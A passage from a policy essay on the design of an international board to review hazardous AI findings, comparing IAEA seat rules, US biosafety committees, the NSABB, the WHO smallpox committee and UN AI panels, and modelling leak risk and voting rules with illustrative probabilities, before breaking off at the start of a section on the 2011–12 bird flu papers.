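Naming the states avoids years of argument over criteria, but the names are very hard to change. Any amendment to the Charter needs ratification by all five permanent members, so none can lose its seat without agreeing to it. The list still reflects who won the Second World War. A similar list for AI could go out of date much sooner, because a leading laboratory can appear within a few years. The two-member Council in the draft treaty would run the same risk.

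### The IAEA formula applied to AI

Suppose an AI board copied Article VI exactly, with the same eight areas, and replaced nuclear technology with a count of notable AI models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* credits the United States with 40 such models in 2024, China with 15 and France with three. Canada, Israel, Saudi Arabia and South Korea had one each. The designated seats would then look like this:

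| Seats | Nuclear technology, 2025–26 | Notable AI models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most advanced | Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Netherlands, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | Canada, China, France, Israel, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, United States, and three states with no models in the count |
| Latin America | Brazil | One state with no models in the count |
| Africa | South Africa | One state with no models in the count |
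| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | One state with no models in the count |
| Eastern Europe | Already covered by Russia | One state with no models in the count |

Only seven states are credited with a model, so the outgoing Board would have to fill the other three top seats from countries tied at zero. It might well choose the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, which have strong researchers. Four areas would then have no member, and each would get a regional seat. Russia and Brazil would be obvious choices for two of these seats, but the Board could not use the count to choose between, say, Singapore and Australia. With 14 designated and 22 elected members, the Board would have 36 seats.

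Israel, Saudi Arabia and South Korea would gain designated seats, and the Netherlands and India would lose theirs. Saudi Arabia, with its single model, would represent the Middle East and South Asia, so India couldn't claim the regional seat and would need one of the three leftover places. Israel can't be elected to the Board because it has long had no area group at the IAEA, but it could hold a designated seat because Article VI puts no regional condition on the top ten.

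The list changes a lot if the board measures computing capacity instead, for example with the TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers. In November 2025 the ten fastest machines were in the United States, Germany, Italy, Japan, Switzerland and Finland. China might not make the top ten states, because Chinese computing centres have largely stopped submitting their newest machines. The regional rule wouldn't give China a seat either, since Japan would already represent the Far East.

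Finland is clearly not ahead of China in AI. The TOP500 also leaves out most of the company data centres that train large models. The research group Epoch AI, which tries to include them, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China about 15%. All other countries shared the remaining tenth, so one new data centre could move a state several ranks. These figures are from 2024 and 2025, and the order below China may well have changed since.

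States would also have an incentive to distort whichever measure the board chose. If seats depended on declared computing capacity, a government could exaggerate its capacity to win a seat, while one that kept its machines secret might lose a seat it deserved. Egypt raised this problem in 1956, arguing that states claiming to be advanced in atomic energy should have to prove it. Proving a claim about AI computing capacity would require inspectors in data centres.

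#### Companies, the European Union and Taiwan

Article IV of the Statute allows only states to be members, so a company's models would qualify its government for a seat. This could be awkward for a company like Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and a parent company based in California. Someone would have to decide whether its models counted for the United Kingdom or the United States.

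The government with the seat might also know less than the company. Governments ran much of the world's nuclear research in the 1950s, but today the people best able to judge a hazardous AI finding often work for private laboratories. A government could bring them as advisers, as the IAEA's Statute allows at the General Conference. But an adviser from an American laboratory would then be reading a Chinese competitor's unpublished work, and the competitor seems unlikely to agree to that.

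The European Union couldn't have a seat either, although the European Commission's AI Office oversees its rules for general-purpose AI models. But at least seven EU member states were on the IAEA Board in 2025–26: France, Germany and the Netherlands by designation, and Belgium, Lithuania, Portugal and Romania by election. If the EU counted as one member, it would probably rank third in AI but have only one vote, so European governments would have good reason to keep the states-only rule.

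Taiwan has the strongest grounds for complaint. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so Taiwan would rank at or near the top on chip production. The Netherlands would also rank high, because the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print those chips. But Beijing would fight any attempt to admit Taiwan to the IAEA as a state, and new members need the approval of the Board and the General Conference. The government in Taipei once held China's place at the IAEA, including its seat on the 1963 Board.

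One precedent could give such outsiders a partial role. In 1961, after the General Conference had again failed to elect an African candidate, the Board invited two African states to take part without a vote. Ghana and Tunisia accepted, though some members called the arrangement "second-class membership". On a board for hazardous findings, an observer who took part fully would read everything and so pose the same risk of a leak as a full member, but would have no vote on what happened to the finding.

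### Should technical leaders have guaranteed seats?

An AI board could get technical expertise without designating seats for countries with advanced laboratories, because it could hire experts from anywhere. The usual argument for designated seats is that these countries have more people who can tell whether a new attack described in a paper works. But governments mostly send diplomats to the IAEA Board and rely on the agency's staff for technical advice. If an AI board did want competent governments, it would do better to measure how well they can test dangerous models. The United Kingdom would probably rank near the top because of its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, even though British companies release few of their own.

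A better argument for guaranteed seats is that they help secure governments' consent. Laboratories in the United States and China would produce most of the findings, and if either government walked out, the board would have much less to review. A guaranteed seat is a small concession to keep them in. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it still has a designated seat at the IAEA. Critics see that seat as a reward for bad behaviour, but defenders can answer that India has stayed inside the agency for decades and lets inspectors into some of its plants.

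This argument applies only to states whose departure would cripple the board, and AI has far fewer than ten of those. On the 2024 count, the evidence for a special seat is overwhelming for two states, arguable for France and very thin for any other. An AI board could designate two or three members and fill the rest by region, perhaps reserving some regional seats for each region's leading states, as the OPCW does.

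Even two or three guaranteed seats would reward the countries whose companies create the hazard. The incentive is probably weak, since few governments would build a frontier laboratory just to get on a board. The conflict of interest is more serious, because governments that want their AI companies to succeed would be judging whether those companies' dangerous discoveries may be made public. The countries most exposed to an attack, such as those with poorly protected water plants, would have to wait their turn for an elected seat. In 1977 Pakistan calculated that a state in Africa or in the Middle East and South Asia waited over nine years on average between terms on the IAEA Board, compared with less than six elsewhere.

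That year the United States argued that technological advancement and financial support should count alongside geography. Bangladesh replied that the Americans had found "a new definition of equitable geographical distribution which relied on abundance of technical knowledge". The complaint would be at least as strong for AI, because a country that merely runs vulnerable software has nothing to bargain with, whereas a uranium producer can argue, as Belgium did in 1956, that the agency couldn't work without its ore.

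The conflict-of-interest rule that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for individual reviewers would be hard to apply to states. If the United States had to step aside whenever an American company made the discovery under review, it would miss a large share of the votes, including many it cared about most, and would have much less reason to stay.

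## Seats for experts and the public: biosafety committees and scientific panels

A good reason to give some seats to individual experts is that a person can step aside from a case more easily than a government can. Biologists have worked under committees with such members for fifty years.

### Committees inside universities

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued its first rules on genetic engineering in 1976. An institution that takes NIH money for this work must have an *institutional biosafety committee* (IBC) to review the experiments. Thousands of these committees now exist.

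NIH requires a biosafety committee to have at least five members. Together they must know enough about genetic engineering to judge whether an experiment is safe and to spot risks to public health or the environment. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community. They might be local health officials or residents active in environmental causes. A committee that reviews certain plant or animal experiments also needs an expert in containing plants or animals. A laboratory that handles the more dangerous pathogens needs a biological safety officer, who also sits on the committee.

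Members can't review their own projects or projects in which they have a direct financial interest. Virginia Tech's *Policy Addressing Conflict of Interest for Members of the IBC* (2011) restates the rule, under which they may only provide information that the committee requests. The rule doesn't exclude a colleague from the same department, and three of the five members can work for the university that will receive the grant. The two outside members are supposed to balance this, but they aren't required to attend meetings. NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* recommends that at least one attend each meeting and lets the institution set the quorum.

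Until recently, people had to request a committee's minutes to find out what it had decided. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) required institutions to post the approved minutes of every meeting from 1 June 2025 onward, and NIH itself began posting committee members' names and roles. Institutions may black out trade secrets, home addresses and details that would directly compromise security, but not information that is already public, such as the name of the lead researcher or the pathogen.

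NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy that would replace the current guidelines and cover nearly all biological hazards to human health, engineered or not. The draft keeps the minimum of five members, states that the two outsiders must have votes, and extends the recusal rule to "any other conflict of interest". But according to a table of changes from NIH (2026), a single member could approve some lower-risk experiments on the committee's behalf, which the current rules forbid, so the outsiders might never see those experiments. NIH took comments until 19 October and planned to publish the final policy in autumn 2026, to take effect six months later.

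Biosafety committees judge containment. Suppose a laboratory wants to learn which mutations let a virus escape a vaccine. The committee would ask what level of containment the virus needs, whether the staff have the right training and what they would do after a spill. If satisfied, it could approve the work. It wouldn't ask who should be allowed to read the list of mutations, although the list might be more dangerous than the virus because anyone can copy it.

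The system can be open because this task is narrow. A description of airlocks and gloves rarely helps an attacker, so NIH can reasonably expect most committees to document their reviews without including secrets. A committee that reviewed the list itself would have to black out the reasons for its decision in the minutes.

A separate US policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), comes closer to judging information. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society. The harm can include an information hazard. Institutions that propose work that comes close to the banned category must set up a review entity of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences and no conflicts of interest. The reviewers and the researcher write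 a plan to reduce the risks, which can include warning journals before submitting a manuscript and managing who receives information.

This is a useful precedent because someone has to consider who might read the findings before they are written. But the reviewers help write the plan whose risks they are supposed to assess. The policy also encourages but does not require institutions to include members of the local community, so the committee with the most say over information may have no outsiders. And the committee has to plan before the experiment, when nobody knows the result. An AI laboratory that accidentally discovered the water-plant method would need a committee that could act after the discovery.

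### The US biosecurity board

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on research that others could misuse. It is the closest American precedent for a board that reviews findings. Its best-known cases were two papers on bird flu in 2011 and 2012.

The charter on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page allows up to 25 voting members. The Secretary of Health and Human Services chooses the chair and appoints the members, who serve as individual experts for overlapping terms of up to four years. The board also includes nonvoting officials from at least eight departments and offices, including Defense, State and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires those eight seats, so the Secretary can add agencies but can't remove any of those eight.

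The board can only advise, and it takes up issues at the government's request. An NIH employee calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda, attends, and may adjourn the meeting in the public interest. NIH also pays for much of the research the board might criticise. This does not mean NIH has steered the board's conclusions, but a sceptic abroad would notice it immediately.

The 2012 and 2016 NSABB charters required every member to hold a security clearance of Secret or higher. The 2024 charter has no such clause. Dropping the requirement makes it easier to recruit scientists, especially at short notice, but a member without a clearance can't read a classified assessment of who might misuse a paper. That member would have to judge the danger from the science alone or take an official's word for the rest.

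By 2026 the board seemed close to dormant. Its charter, filed on 7 April 2024, was due to expire after two years unless renewed. In early September 2026 NIH's page still showed the old charter, and there seems to have been no renewal notice, although the law still requires the board to exist. The department named a new chair, Rachel Levinson, in January 2025 (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2025), but the last meeting listed was in November 2024. The page listed only five voting members, along with eleven non-voting officials.

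Those five are a research administrator, a safety manager at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, a biomedical engineer, a hospital preparedness specialist and an emeritus immunologist. The charter suggests about twenty fields, including intelligence, law enforcement, scientific publishing and "public perspective", but the Secretary doesn't have to make sure any of them is represented. The board's estimated budget was $147,127 a year plus a fifth of one employee's time. That may be enough for three meetings a year, but a board that had to read dangerous AI papers within days would need far more.

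Part of the board's unfinished assignment was to advise the government on how to limit the risks from AI models and datasets that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, including how researchers should share results and who should get access to the models. The page lists no report on this, and the 2024 policy that prompted the request is no longer in force.

The July 2026 policy that replaced it doesn't mention the NSABB. It creates a new "independent third-party review body" to advise agencies on research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. Agencies should get its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. The body must supply its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year. However, the agencies that fund the research also set up the body, and its members can include government officials, so it is less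 independent than "third-party" suggests. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, dates the policy's release to 28 July and notes that agencies had 90 days to establish the body. That deadline passed in October, and no list of members seems to have been published.

### The smallpox committee

The NSABB answers to one government, while the World Health Organization (WHO) has a committee for variola, the smallpox virus, which concerns every government although only two officially hold it. After doctors eradicated smallpox, the remaining stocks of the virus went to laboratories at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in the United States and VECTOR, a research centre in Russia.

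WHO set up its Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research in 1999 to help carry out a resolution on destroying the virus stocks. Its members come from all the WHO regions, and outside scientists advise them. According to WHO, the committee oversees all research with the live virus, safety inspections at both laboratories, the sequencing of the virus's genome and the distribution of its DNA to other researchers. Overseeing the distribution of DNA resembles the work of a board for hazardous findings, because the committee has to consider who else should be allowed to have something dangerous.

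The United States and Russia have argued for keeping the smallpox virus to develop drugs, vaccines and tests. Many other states want it destroyed. An escape would harm them too, and the samples originally came from patients in dozens of countries, so these states can reasonably argue that the virus never belonged only to the United States and Russia.

In 2005, governments and campaign groups objected to the committee's support for an American request to genetically engineer the smallpox virus and put some of its genes into related viruses. The matter went to the World Health Assembly, where all WHO members have a vote. According to the campaigners, the Assembly did not uphold the committee's approval, and WHO later improved the committee's regional balance and made its work more open. If that is right, the committee's scientists had approved work that governments would not accept, and a more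 representative committee might have anticipated the objection.

WHO also tried using one group of experts to check another. In 2007 the Assembly asked for a major review of the research programme so that it could reach a consensus in 2011 on when to destroy the virus. The committee decided to commission a survey of the published and unpublished research. WHO's *Advisory Group of Independent Experts to review the smallpox research programme (AGIES)* (2010) records that WHO also convened a separate advisory group for the review. This arrangement is sensible because specialists know the unpublished work but may have spent their careers on it.

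The Assembly still put off the decision in 2011. The experts could say which projects needed live virus, but they had no special authority to say how much risk Kenya should accept so that an American laboratory could finish a drug trial. An AI board would face the same gap between technical questions and questions about acceptable risk. It would also lack an advantage that WHO has, because inspectors can count vials in two laboratories but can't count the copies of a paper.

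### The AI panels

Two international panels already assess AI. The UN General Assembly set the rules for the first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The Secretary-General recommends 40 members from an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. Members serve in a personal capacity and have to disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. The Assembly approved the first 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

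The cap on nationality means that Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four of the 40 seats. This keeps the panel from appearing to be dominated by the leading AI powers, but the United States, which has the most advanced laboratories, still opposed its appointment. It would probably object more strongly if the panel asked to see those laboratories' secrets.

The other panel advises the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular survey of the science of AI risk. About thirty governments, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominate a representative. The representatives comment on drafts, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers decide what goes in. This works well for a survey of the evidence, because a government that dislikes the result can publish a reply.

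Neither panel has a right to see restricted information. The UN panel's task is to assess existing research, and the resolution that created it doesn't provide for security clearances or let it demand documents. It could ask OpenAI for records of the breach at Hugging Face, but OpenAI could refuse. A nominee to the other panel may hold a clearance at home, but that wouldn't entitle them to share classified evidence with colleagues from thirty countries. Both panels could help a review board by setting out what attackers can already learn from public sources. If either panel became the board, its members would have to be chosen again, because they weren't selected for their ability to keep secrets.

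### Are experts neutral?

Experts are probably better than diplomats at judging a finding on its merits when the question is technical, such as whether a redacted paper still reveals the method. The argument for giving them seats depends on this judgment, but experts also have interests of their own that could sway it.

Experts on a board may have a stake in the field they judge. A researcher who publishes attacks on AI models may worry about the precedent if the board restricts a paper, while an employee of a company that sells the models may be glad to see an embarrassing result withheld. These interests favor opposite decisions, which helps a little, but a board can't count on them to cancel out.

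Recusal works when a member has a stake in a particular paper, but it works poorly when nearly everyone qualified has a stake in the field. It can also leave a small board with very few members. Under the NSABB's charter, a quorum is a majority of the eligible voting members, not counting anyone recused. If two of the five listed members stepped aside, two of the remaining three could hold a valid meeting. A board that expects frequent recusals needs a long list of substitutes who have already passed any security checks it requires.

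Nationality is harder to handle because members can't recuse themselves from every finding that affects their country. An expert who serves in a personal capacity is still a citizen of some country, often has a publicly funded job, and may have a legal duty to report what she learns. The current chair of the smallpox committee works at a British defence laboratory. That is a natural place to find someone who understands smallpox, and nothing suggests that it has affected his advice, but a state suspicious of Britain could object without evidence of bias.

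Experts also depend on whoever appoints or clears them, and fixed terms do not protect them if someone can end the terms early. *Scientific American*'s *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* reports that all 22 members of the board that oversees the US National Science Foundation lost their posts on one Friday in April 2026. They had six-year terms, staggered to prevent a complete turnover, and received no explanation.

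Requiring a clearance gives the agency that grants it subtle influence over the board. The agency can decide who is eligible, and people who have spent years working with security officials may be more inclined to trust them. It usually also supplies the evidence about who might misuse a finding. Members have few ways to check that evidence, so they may defer to the agency even without any pressure. One NSABB member alleged that the government had slanted the briefing before the board's second vote on the bird flu papers. An international board could reduce the problem by hearing from several countries' agencies, but it would need a way to resolve disagreements between them.

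Review boards usually have mixed membership. *Senate Report 118-264* describes a U.S. bill for a nine-member board on risky biological research, with an executive director, five scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. All but the director would have to come from outside government. Members would file disclosure reports, and the board's decisions would bind federal agencies. Congress did not pass the bill before its session ended in January 2025. The mix is sensible because a virologist and a security expert are likely to make different mistakes, but every seat would go to a professional, and five of the nine would go to the life sciences.

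Lay members help decide how much danger other people should have to live with, which expertise alone can't settle. The two outsiders on a biosafety committee represent the neighbourhood because a leak would reach it first. In the water case, everyone with tap water could be affected, so a board would have to choose its public members differently. The most useful might be people who run exposed systems in countries without leading laboratories, such as a water engineer from Nairobi. She could tell the board how long her plant would need to replace its equipment and what kind of warning she could use, even if she knew nothing about training AI models.

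A lay member would be one more person who could leak the finding. The board could show her only a redacted version, but then she would have to trust the experts to tell her truthfully what they had removed and why. It would be better to let a few lay members read everything, under the same security checks and logs as the scientists. If the scientists can't explain the danger to an experienced engineer who has read the full paper, they probably haven't justified withholding the paper from everyone else.

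## Board size, voting rules and errors

Each seat on a board adds a person who could leak a finding and a vote that could be right or wrong. Basic probability shows roughly how the risks of a leak and of a wrong decision change with the board's size. The leak and error rates used here are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a board like this.

### The chance of a leak

As with the recipients of a finding, if each of n members independently leaks with probability p in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at an illustrative 1%, it rises quickly:

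| Members | Body of that size | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Council in the draft treaty | 2% | 10% |
| 35 | IAEA Board of Governors | 30% | 83% |
| 193 | UN General Assembly | 86% | Over 99% |

The last column matters for cases like the water plants, where defenders may need years to replace their equipment.

Each member state also brings many people who could leak a finding. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated leak rates from three scandals that insiders exposed, including the NSA's mass surveillance and the FBI's faulty forensics. The estimates range from about 4 to 245 leaks per million people per year. At the highest rate, a delegation of about 41 people would have a 1% chance of a leak each year, and a government could easily show a finding to that many diplomats, intelligence officers and scientists.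 Grimes used generous headcounts, which lowers the estimates, but only looked at secrets that came out, which raises them. The estimates also don't cover officials who pass a method to a foreign intelligence service and never get caught.

Some members will be much less careful than others. Suppose 34 members each have a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year and the 35th has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 23%, compared with about 3% without the 35th member. Microsoft may have had a similar problem with a programme that gives security companies early warning of flaws in its products. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2025), Microsoft told participants about one flaw three times between 24 June and 7 July 2025, and Chinese hackers began exploiting it on 7 July. The timing suggests a leak but doesn't prove one. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings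 to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft then limited access for participants in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. An international board couldn't copy that rule, because many of its members would be governments.

A board can sometimes trace a leak to a member. Microsoft removed a Chinese company from the same programme in 2012 for leaking details of a flaw, according to TMCnet's *Microsoft Probes Potential MAPP Leak Following SharePoint Breaches*. Members who expect the board to catch them have more reason to be careful, and a board that learns of a leak quickly can still warn defenders.

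In October 2026 a much larger group failed to keep a secret. Researchers had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and close to 100 vendors were preparing for the release of the fixes under an embargo, according to *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). If each vendor had a 1% chance of leaking per year, a leak would have been only about 18% likely, even if all of them had known for ten weeks. But the embargo broke in several places on the same day, according to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026). One leak came from a forum user who had heard about the flaws from a contact and didn't know about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Once the news was out, others had less reason to wait, so the leaks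 weren't independent. One case can't establish a rate, but 1% looks too low for a group that large and loosely organized.

Outsiders can also make the same finding independently. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the security company Calif independently reported the same underlying flaw on the same day in August. In October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a software security company, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive says the company found the flaw that night with its own tools and a basic prompt to an AI model.

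If outsiders rediscover a finding with probability q in a year, the chance that it gets out is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ. If q is an illustrative 50% and p is still 1%, the chance is 51% with two members and 65% with 35. The larger board adds 14 percentage points of risk, compared with 28 when outsiders cannot rediscover the finding. The case for a tiny board is therefore weakest for findings that are easy to rediscover.

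### The chance of a wrong decision

A member may also release a finding deliberately, mistakenly believing that this will do more good than harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this happens more often in larger groups. Suppose several people can each publish a finding, and each wants to publish only if that would be good for the world. They all estimate the benefit with some error. If publication would in fact be harmful, most of them may see this, but the finding will still be published if one person overestimates the benefit enough. A larger group is more likely to include such a person. This is the *unilateralist's curse*, and it can occur even when no one is selfish or biased.

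Chainguard's decision during the PHP embargo has the same structure. The company shipped fixed versions of PHP more than six hours early because its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, believed attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that attackers had only been probing. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the visible leak, so Lorenc had some reason to worry. But about 100 vendors had the same choice, and any one of them could end the embargo by shipping early.

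A vote can reduce this problem. Suppose a board has five members, and each independently approves a harmful release with probability 0.2 and a beneficial one with probability 0.8. Both numbers are illustrative. The finding stays secret unless enough members vote to release it:

| Votes needed to release | Harmful finding released | Beneficial finding released |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 67% | 99.97% |
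| Three (majority) | 6% | 94% |
| Four | 0.7% | 74% |
| Five (unanimity) | 0.03% | 33% |

Requiring a unanimous vote prevents almost all harmful releases, but it also blocks two-thirds of the beneficial ones. In the water case, the water companies could miss a warning they need.

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) give the chance that a committee approves a case when at least k of its n members must vote for it. If each member independently approves with probability p, this chance is the sum of C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members from n. They show that a simple majority is best when members are as likely to reject a good case as to approve a bad one, and when approving every case without review would do as much good as harm.

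The best rule for other cases depends on how bad each mistake is. In the five-member example, each member is four times as likely to vote for release if the finding is beneficial as if it is harmful, and four times as likely to vote against release if it is harmful as if it is beneficial. If harmful and beneficial findings are equally common, a 3–2 vote for release means the odds are 4 to 1 that the finding is beneficial. A 4–1 vote makes them 64 to 1, and a 5–0 vote makes them 1,024 to 1. The board should therefore require four votes if releasing a harmful finding is ten times as bad as withholding a beneficial one, and all five if it is a hundred times as bad. If it is more than 1,024 times as bad, the board should release nothing, even after a unanimous vote. This ratio is hard to estimate, partly because withholding a warning could lead to the same poisoned water supply as publishing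 the attack.

With these error rates, only the margin matters, so a 20–15 vote is as informative as a 5–0 vote. A 35-member board could therefore get the same protection by requiring 20 votes as a five-member board gets by requiring unanimity. By the same reasoning, the US biosecurity board's 12–6 vote in 2012 for publishing a bird flu paper was stronger evidence than a 5–0 vote, if its members judged independently.

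### What happens in a deadlock

The results for unanimity reverse if a finding is published unless the board agrees to withhold it, because any member who mistakenly favours publication can block the restriction. With the same error rates, such a board would release 67% of harmful findings, instead of 0.03%, and would wrongly withhold almost no beneficial ones. Bostrom and colleagues treat the power to block a decision as the same curse "with merely the sign reversed". The draft treaty has a version of this default, since an emergency restriction lapses unless both Council members approve it. If each member wrongly refused 20% of the time, 36% of harmful findings would be published.

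Majority rule is much less sensitive to the default. If all five members vote, it gets 6% of cases wrong under either default. But the default matters when members abstain. If 17 members of a 35-seat board vote to publish, 15 vote to withhold and three abstain, the 17 votes are enough under the IAEA's usual rule, which requires a majority of those voting. If the rule required a majority of all seats, the default would apply.

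Even without a formal deadlock, a board that needs consensus may take too long to act. A PHP developer found the first signs of a security flaw in 2024, but the security team worked by consensus and couldn't choose between several imperfect fixes. Work stalled and restarted over months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions. Consensus was only part of the problem, because the Foundation also blames a shortage of staff, and nobody then knew how to exploit the flaw. Without an agreed fix, the flaw stayed in place until others found it.

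A review board could change its default over time. For example, it could keep a new finding secret for the first ninety days, then publish it unless a majority votes to keep it secret. This would protect against a hasty, irreversible release and prevent a minority from keeping the finding secret forever.

### Why states aren't independent voters

If 35 independent members were each right 80% of the time, a simple majority would release a harmful finding only about once in 29,000 cases. No real committee is that reliable. One reason, which Dietrich and List give in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, is that jurors usually see the same evidence, so misleading evidence misleads many of them at once, and adding jurors doesn't help. On a review board, everyone might rely on the same staff briefing. If the briefing were misleading in 5% of cases, the board would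 probably get most of those cases wrong whether it had five members or 193.

States also coordinate their votes with allies. Suppose the 35 members vote in three blocs of 15, 12 and 8. Any two blocs make a majority, so the board in effect has three voters. If each bloc wrongly approves a harmful release 20% of the time, the board does so about 10% of the time, more often than five independent experts would. All 35 governments have still read the finding, so the chance of a leak remains 30% a year.

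A state's vote may also reflect its interests rather than its best estimate of what is good for the world. Such a vote isn't an error in the sense of these calculations, and a larger majority needn't be more likely to be right. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) describes a machine-learning experiment in which three parties voted on changes to a shared model. Under a two-thirds majority rule, two parties passed a change that didn't affect them but harmed the third. Requiring unanimity prevented this, but when the data were noisy, a mistaken party vetoed the correct fix in 32 of 200 runs. The experiment is only an analogy, but a review board could easily face the same choice. Most members might vote to publish a flaw in equipment that only a few countries use, but giving those countries a veto would also let them block warnings that others need.

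### A veto for a state that gains from secrecy

The same five-member board, with majority rule and secrecy as the default, could give one member a veto over release. If that member is as honest and accurate as the others, the share of harmful findings released falls from 6% to 4%, while the share of beneficial ones falls from 94% to 78%. Even then, the veto is worthwhile only if releasing a harmful finding is a much worse mistake than withholding a beneficial one.

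The result is far worse if the veto holder gains from secrecy. A government that can use an encryption flaw to read its rivals' messages has a reason to veto every warning about it, however accurate the other members are. If the holder had such an interest in half of the beneficial findings and vetoed all of those, only 39% of beneficial findings would be published. The other members might not be able to tell why the holder was using its veto. Bostrom and colleagues note that governments often defend vetoes at the UN Security Council by appealing to the common good, and some of those appeals may be sincere.

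Making publication the default would remove this power, but a state that wanted to embarrass a rival's laboratory could then force publication of a dangerous method by refusing to restrict it. A board might instead let a veto stand only if independent experts confirmed the factual claim behind it, for example that a redacted paper still reveals the method. A similar rule resolved the conflicts in the machine-learning experiment, but the checkers there had the true answer, so the rule was bound to work. Real checkers could be wrong, and they couldn't decide whether a government's intelligence needs outweigh a bank's need to protect its customers.

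### Choosing the members

With the same illustrative rates, expanding the board from five to fifteen independent members would cut the share of harmful findings that a majority releases from 6% to 0.4%, but raise the yearly chance of a leak from 5% to 14%. Because the leak risk is per year and the voting error is per finding, the better size depends on how many harmful findings arrive each year. The larger board adds more leak risk than it removes in voting errors if there is one a year, but is better if there are two or more. This assumes that a leak exposes a single finding, though a careless member might expose everything in the files.

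The calculations also give a good reason to prefer members who think independently. A third ally who always votes with two others is one more person who has read the finding, but adds almost no judgment. The board could have fewer readers if only a few members read the full finding and the rest got a summary, but everyone who voted based on the summary would then share its mistakes.

Majority rule only works if the losing side complies, because any member who has the full text of a finding can still publish it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a project to cool the climate, where one nation wants a vote but will go ahead whatever the result. They think it may be fair to exclude that nation, since it wants to influence the others without accepting the same limits. The case for excluding such a nation from a review board is stronger, because a seat would also give it the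 method described in the finding, but its laboratories might be the ones that produce most of the findings.

A member who defies the majority is sometimes right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the people cleared to read them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote that included outsiders might have favored the leak. They leave open whether the voters should be everyone who could act, everyone competent to judge, or everyone the decision affects. That choice depends on whose losses count, which can't be determined from leak rates or error rates.

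## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In late 2011 the US biosecurity board, acting much as a board for hazardous AI findings would, advised two journals to publish the conclusions of two bird flu papers without the dangerous details. Only people with a legitimate need would see those details. By the following summer the journals had published both papers with the details included.

### Two papers and a promise

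The papers concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. AFP's *Go-ahead for bird flu study publication after security check* (2012) gives the WHO's count at the time as 345 deaths in 584 known cases. The virus hardly ever passed between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread through the air between mammals.

NIH paid two teams to find out. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. Both made viruses that spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Kawaoka's virus was a hybrid of bird flu and a milder flu virus, so it worried people less. Public health laboratories could use the results to check whether viruses in birds were changing in the same way, but someone else could use the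 results to make a dangerous virus.

The panel that recommended this kind of research in 2006 paid close attention to laboratory safety but hardly discussed misuse, according to *Scientific American*'s *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* (2012). The board became involved only after Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. On 12 October 2011 eight members received copies by courier, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The board spent five and a half weeks on the papers, including more than 24 hours of conference calls, and unanimously recommended redaction. It had never before recommended restricting a paper. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction at first but came to think the experiments were too easy to repeat.

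The Department of Health and Human Services accepted the advice and passed it to the authors and journals, who were free to ignore it. In its statement of 20 December, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the department said the government was working on secure access for people with a legitimate need. The journals were willing to leave the details out only if the government set up this access. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that *Science* wanted a written plan for giving the details to every responsible scientist who asked for them as part of their work. Access would have been very broad, and nobody had worked out how to manage it.

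In January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers agreed to suspend this work for 60 days, to give governments and other organisations time to find a solution.

### Twenty-two people in Geneva

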